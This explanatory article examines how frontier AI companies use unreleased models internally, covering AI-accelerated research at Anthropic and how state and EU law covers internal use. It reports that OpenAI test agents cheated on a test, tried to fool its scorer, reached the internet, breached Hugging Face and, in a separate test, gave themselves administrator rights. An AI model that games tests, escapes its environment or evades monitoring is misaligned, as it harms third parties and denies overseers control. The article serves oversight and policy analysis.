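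The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they thought would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong about how the scorer worked, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Some agents refused to join in, and Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is therefore strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm another company without any long-term plan, though it does little to show that models are scheming.

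It also supports the second premise, that models have fewer safeguards inside a company. OpenAI had left out protections that its customers' models have, because it wanted to measure the greatest harm the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI already had software that read its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

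In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI discovered the attack through an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. No employee had directed these agents, so harm is possible even if employees are easier to supervise than the public.

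The model was also not internally deployed in the strict sense, because OpenAI was only testing it. METR had recommended in 2025 that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Following this advice would not have been enough here, since the harm happened during such a test. Earlier testing makes a company safer only if the tests are strongly isolated and monitored.

The two investigations complement each other, but they do not corroborate everything. METR and Redwood took no payment and examined about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked or the full extent of the breach, so the figures on safeguards are OpenAI's own. Their work also mostly stopped at 13 July, while agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before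 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model from the same family as Astra gave itself administrator rights in a separate test. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement that no model planned for release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face, but the problem was evidently not confined to one prototype.

OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards models for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for deployment. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during this kind of training or during tests.

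### How much AI speeds up AI research

The danger of a company pulling ahead unseen depends heavily on how much its models speed up its research. In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", partly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used the model, but METR thought the survey's sample size, wording and framing made it poor evidence. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. AI could also speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR had seen more than the public had. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that Anthropic redacted from the published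 report.

By August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment, because models could already do nearly everything on its most concrete tests, so the tests no longer measured improvements. Anthropic still considered the risk low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the chance of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

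Anthropic was treating a doubling of the pace of progress as an important threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

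METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, investigating the question at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, figures on staffing and computing power, and internal performance data for released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If progress rose from one unit a month to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit.

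Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Still, even the lowest figure is an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the result was so far from what the assessors expected, it is less likely to reflect their bias.

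The speed-up in AI progress is much easier to see when unreleased models are included. Adding recent internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made untenable the explanation that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, which Mowshowitz pointed out someone could argue from public models alone. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

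METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence means that even an investigation with unusually good access only partly addresses the complaint that outsiders cannot see what happens inside the company. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the estimate.

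## What companies must do and disclose about internal use

An AI law can start to apply to a model when a company trains it, starts using it, or offers it to others. A duty that begins only when a model is sold might never apply to one like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff use heavily but customers may never get.

Many laws impose duties that depend on the meaning of "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts in the US and the EU, and found that in most of them the word could mean more than public release. Colorado's AI Act defines it as using a high-risk AI system, without specifying who the user is. The VET AI Act, a bill in the US Senate, expressly includes companies that operate a system "for internal use".

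This finding is less useful than it looks, partly because many of the texts were only bills, one of which Virginia's governor vetoed. Even where a law covers internal use, its duties may have little to do with the dangers of a powerful model. In one example from Stix and colleagues, a developer uses AI to assign tasks to its engineers. A bill in Washington State would forbid the developer to discriminate among them, but that ban would not prevent theft of the model.

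California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Internal use therefore doesn't count as deployment, but the law adds separate duties for it. New York copied the definition and the duties almost word for word.

A narrow definition without such additions leaves a large gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. The bill would make developers of advanced AI hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment "outside the custody of the developer", which would not deter a company that never planned to release the model.

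### Model 2 under state and European law

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and New York uses the same thresholds. Anthropic's revenue is well above that level, and a model stronger than Claude Mythos 5 almost certainly exceeds the computing threshold.

| Law | What Anthropic would owe for Model 2 | Who gets it, and when | What the public sees |
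|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework covering internal use, and summaries of its internal risk assessments | Summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months | The framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, and registration of the company | Summaries go to the Department of Financial Services every three months, from 2027 | The framework and a list of registered companies |
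| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in California, and an independent audit | Summaries go to the state emergency agency every three months; yearly audits start in 2028 | The framework and published audit results |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety framework and, if the model counts as "on the market", a report on its use | Both go to the EU's AI Office | Not the full report |

California's law, which has applied since January 2026, requires a company to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company does not have to mention Model 2 in the framework. It must publish a transparency report, which is more detailed, only when it deploys a model to third parties.

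An August 2025 draft of SB 53 analysed in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) had a section on publishing internal-use assessments. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law also exempts the summaries from public records requests.

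Outsiders know about Model 2 mainly because Anthropic described it in a risk report. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic promises in its safety policy to cover internal models that may pose greater risks than its public ones. SB 53 could make such a promise binding because it penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, though this also gives company lawyers a reason to promise less.

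California's duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, or to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it did not have to report it to California.

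The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's law in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A company needs the state's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set another "reasonable schedule" itself. Repeat violations can carry penalties of $3 million each. New York can also add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the public may eventually see more there than in California.

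Any large company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York must register with the state. Registration shows the state which companies to watch, but companies have to list their owners and contacts, not their models, so it would not reveal Model 2. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If nobody in New York worked on Model 2 or used it, Anthropic could argue that the law did not apply.

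Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its duty to send summaries, described in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), closely follows California's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the assessments are confidential. The annual audit requirement is new. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York only ask companies to describe how they use outside assessors. In Illinois, a company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

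According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. For Model 2, that should include whether Anthropic followed the internal-use part of its framework. The law also provides for conflict-of-interest screening of auditors and has rules on publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But a company could write a weak framework and still pass the audit by following it.

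### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

The EU AI Act is harder to apply, because it treats an AI system differently from the general-purpose model inside it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls its coverage of internal deployment an open question. The argument that it covers Model 2 has three steps:

1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
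2. It applies to a general-purpose model only once the company places the model on the market.
3. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.

Model 2 needs tools and permissions to write code and work as an agent, so it is almost certainly part of a larger system. If Anthropic's staff in Europe use that system, the Act seems to apply. Pistillo thinks the Act could also apply to a system that runs only in the US if staff in Europe use its output.

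Anthropic would have two possible defences, but neither fits Model 2 well. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models is not scientific research in the Act's sense. Recital 97 also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But if Model 2 generates the data that trains Anthropic's next product, its work is arguably essential to that product. Recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, however, so a court might not give Recital 97 enough weight for this argument to succeed.

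The Act's Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Measure 7.1 requires companies that have signed the code to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This disclosure would be unusually relevant for Model 2, but it goes in a report that is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal-only models, regulators mostly get a high-level framework.

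That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, which they also think covers most internal models. If building Model 2 into an internal system puts it on the market, the company should have to submit the full report as well. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a company could defend sending only the framework. Signatories must still report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, even if they never release the model.

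### Gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper find three recurring weaknesses in the laws and bills they examined. One is unclear scope. California and New York both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Model 2 would qualify on any ordinary reading, but a model that twenty researchers use every day might not.

Internal models also change constantly. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and giving it new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's criteria. A summary every three months would eventually cover the change, but only in outline.

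Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which models exist. They can't ask about a model they have never heard of, and a model without customers generates no complaints or independent tests. Whistleblowers are therefore important. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, and requires large developers to give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. New York's act has no such protections.

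Kwon and Casper suggest basing a company's duties on how it uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would fit Model 2 well, but regulators would have to rely on the company's own account of that use. A limit on the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to check, but it might cover a harmless model that answers millions of simple questions and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

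Federal policy currently relies on the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They will have to choose auditors at least a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. The Accord could bring an auditor into Anthropic a year before Illinois requires one, but a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

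### What became of the 2025 proposals

Stix and colleagues looked for models in other dangerous industries. In the US, a manufacturer needs a federal permit to test a new pesticide, and a laboratory must register before it can even possess certain pathogens. Their own proposals were milder and relied on the companies themselves:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal models and test for scheming before staff start using them.
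- They should set rules on who may use each model and for what.
- An internal team should run the tests, and an independent board should decide whether the company may use the model.
- Selected officials should receive test results and a system card before internal use begins.
- Companies and governments should prepare emergency plans together.

Lawmakers have adopted some of these proposals. Safety frameworks must now cover internal use, and state agencies receive regular summaries. But neither California nor New York requires an independent board, a system card before internal use, or joint emergency plans. The board was the most ambitious proposal because it could have stopped a company from using a model like Model 2 at all.

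California and New York do not directly require the early testing that Lawrence Chan recommended in METR's January 2025 article. They ask companies to explain how they review risk assessments when deciding on extensive internal use. Some testing happens anyway. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely to staff. This precaution is useful, but a day is very little time to find a fault that a model might be hiding.

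*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called for regular reports on internal models and for outside evaluation or oversight, according to Charnock and colleagues. Regular reporting is the most widely adopted idea from the 2025 debate. Outside checks have come more slowly, and Illinois's audits are still more than a year away.

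California's law leaves open what a summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose four kinds of information, with several questions under each.

| Kind of information | Sample question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | It shows what a thief could gain |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | An unreviewed fault could pass into the next model |
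| Safety mitigations | How has the company stress-tested its safeguards? | A safeguard may fail against a model that tries to evade it |
| Governance | Which uses of internal models are prohibited? | It shows whether the company has considered, for example, a model changing its own weights |

They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card because system cards normally accompany a release, so Model 2 might never appear in one.

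### The case against disclosure

One reasonable objection companies have to answering such questions is that the answers reveal research strategy. If Anthropic said how much computing power it devoted to Model 2, a rival could infer its priorities, and news of a related model might reveal a training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying sensitive details or giving relative figures. This would protect most commercial plans, but the field moves so fast that a delay long enough to protect a secret may also make the information useless to the public.

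Disclosure might also spur rivals, since a company that learns a competitor has moved much of its computing power to automated research may feel compelled to do the same. The risk is real, but public reports already reveal a good deal about the race. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence but not the main estimate of its pace, so it evidently considered the details more dangerous to publish than the estimate.

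The worry that disclosure will help attackers is strongest for safeguards, because a description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. General training methods are safer to publish. For sensitive details of safeguards, giving outside researchers private access works better than publishing. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These would have gone undiscovered without his access, and it would have been reckless to publish them before Anthropic had fixed them.

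Reporting also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, and expect later reports to reuse existing tests. That is plausible for a company like Anthropic, which already writes long risk reports, but they did not estimate how much work reporting would take. They also warn that a company may avoid looking for faults if it would have to disclose them. Confidential reports reduce the embarrassment, but a company may still fear how a regulator will respond to bad news.

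They generally propose giving the public a redacted summary and giving regulators or trusted auditors a fuller report. Outsiders' ability to check a company's claims would then depend on what they can see beyond the report. Suppose Anthropic said that human experts reviewed 90% of the changes Model 2 made to its training code. A member of the public could not test this. A regulator could compare the figure with earlier reports, but an inflated figure might be consistent with them. An auditor with access to the code and the review records could pick a few hundred changes and count how many the experts had reviewed.

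Fuller reports are not enough without access to the records behind them. California and New York require only summaries, and Kwon and Casper find that neither state's law provides a way to verify them independently. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies that redact a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. But the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties and far less for the largest, so the threat of exposure by an employee or auditor is probably a stronger deterrent.

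Even when the auditor is good, the public must trust the auditor instead of the company, as readers of METR's redacted assessment had to trust METR.

Some critics would prefer no new duties on internal use. The industry group TechNet was among those that opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis, though they objected to the bill as a whole. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But she signed amendments in March 2026 that kept the duties on internal use.

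The best argument against regulating internal use is that research and use are hard to separate. A team that tries a new model on real code is doing both. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Secrets sent to several state agencies could also leak. A critic might add that ordinary law already lets victims sue a company whose model harms them.

These are good reasons not to require a permit for every experiment, but much weaker reasons not to require a confidential quarterly summary from a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit can compensate a victim only after the harm, and only if the victim knows whom to sue. OpenAI did not come forward until five days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach.
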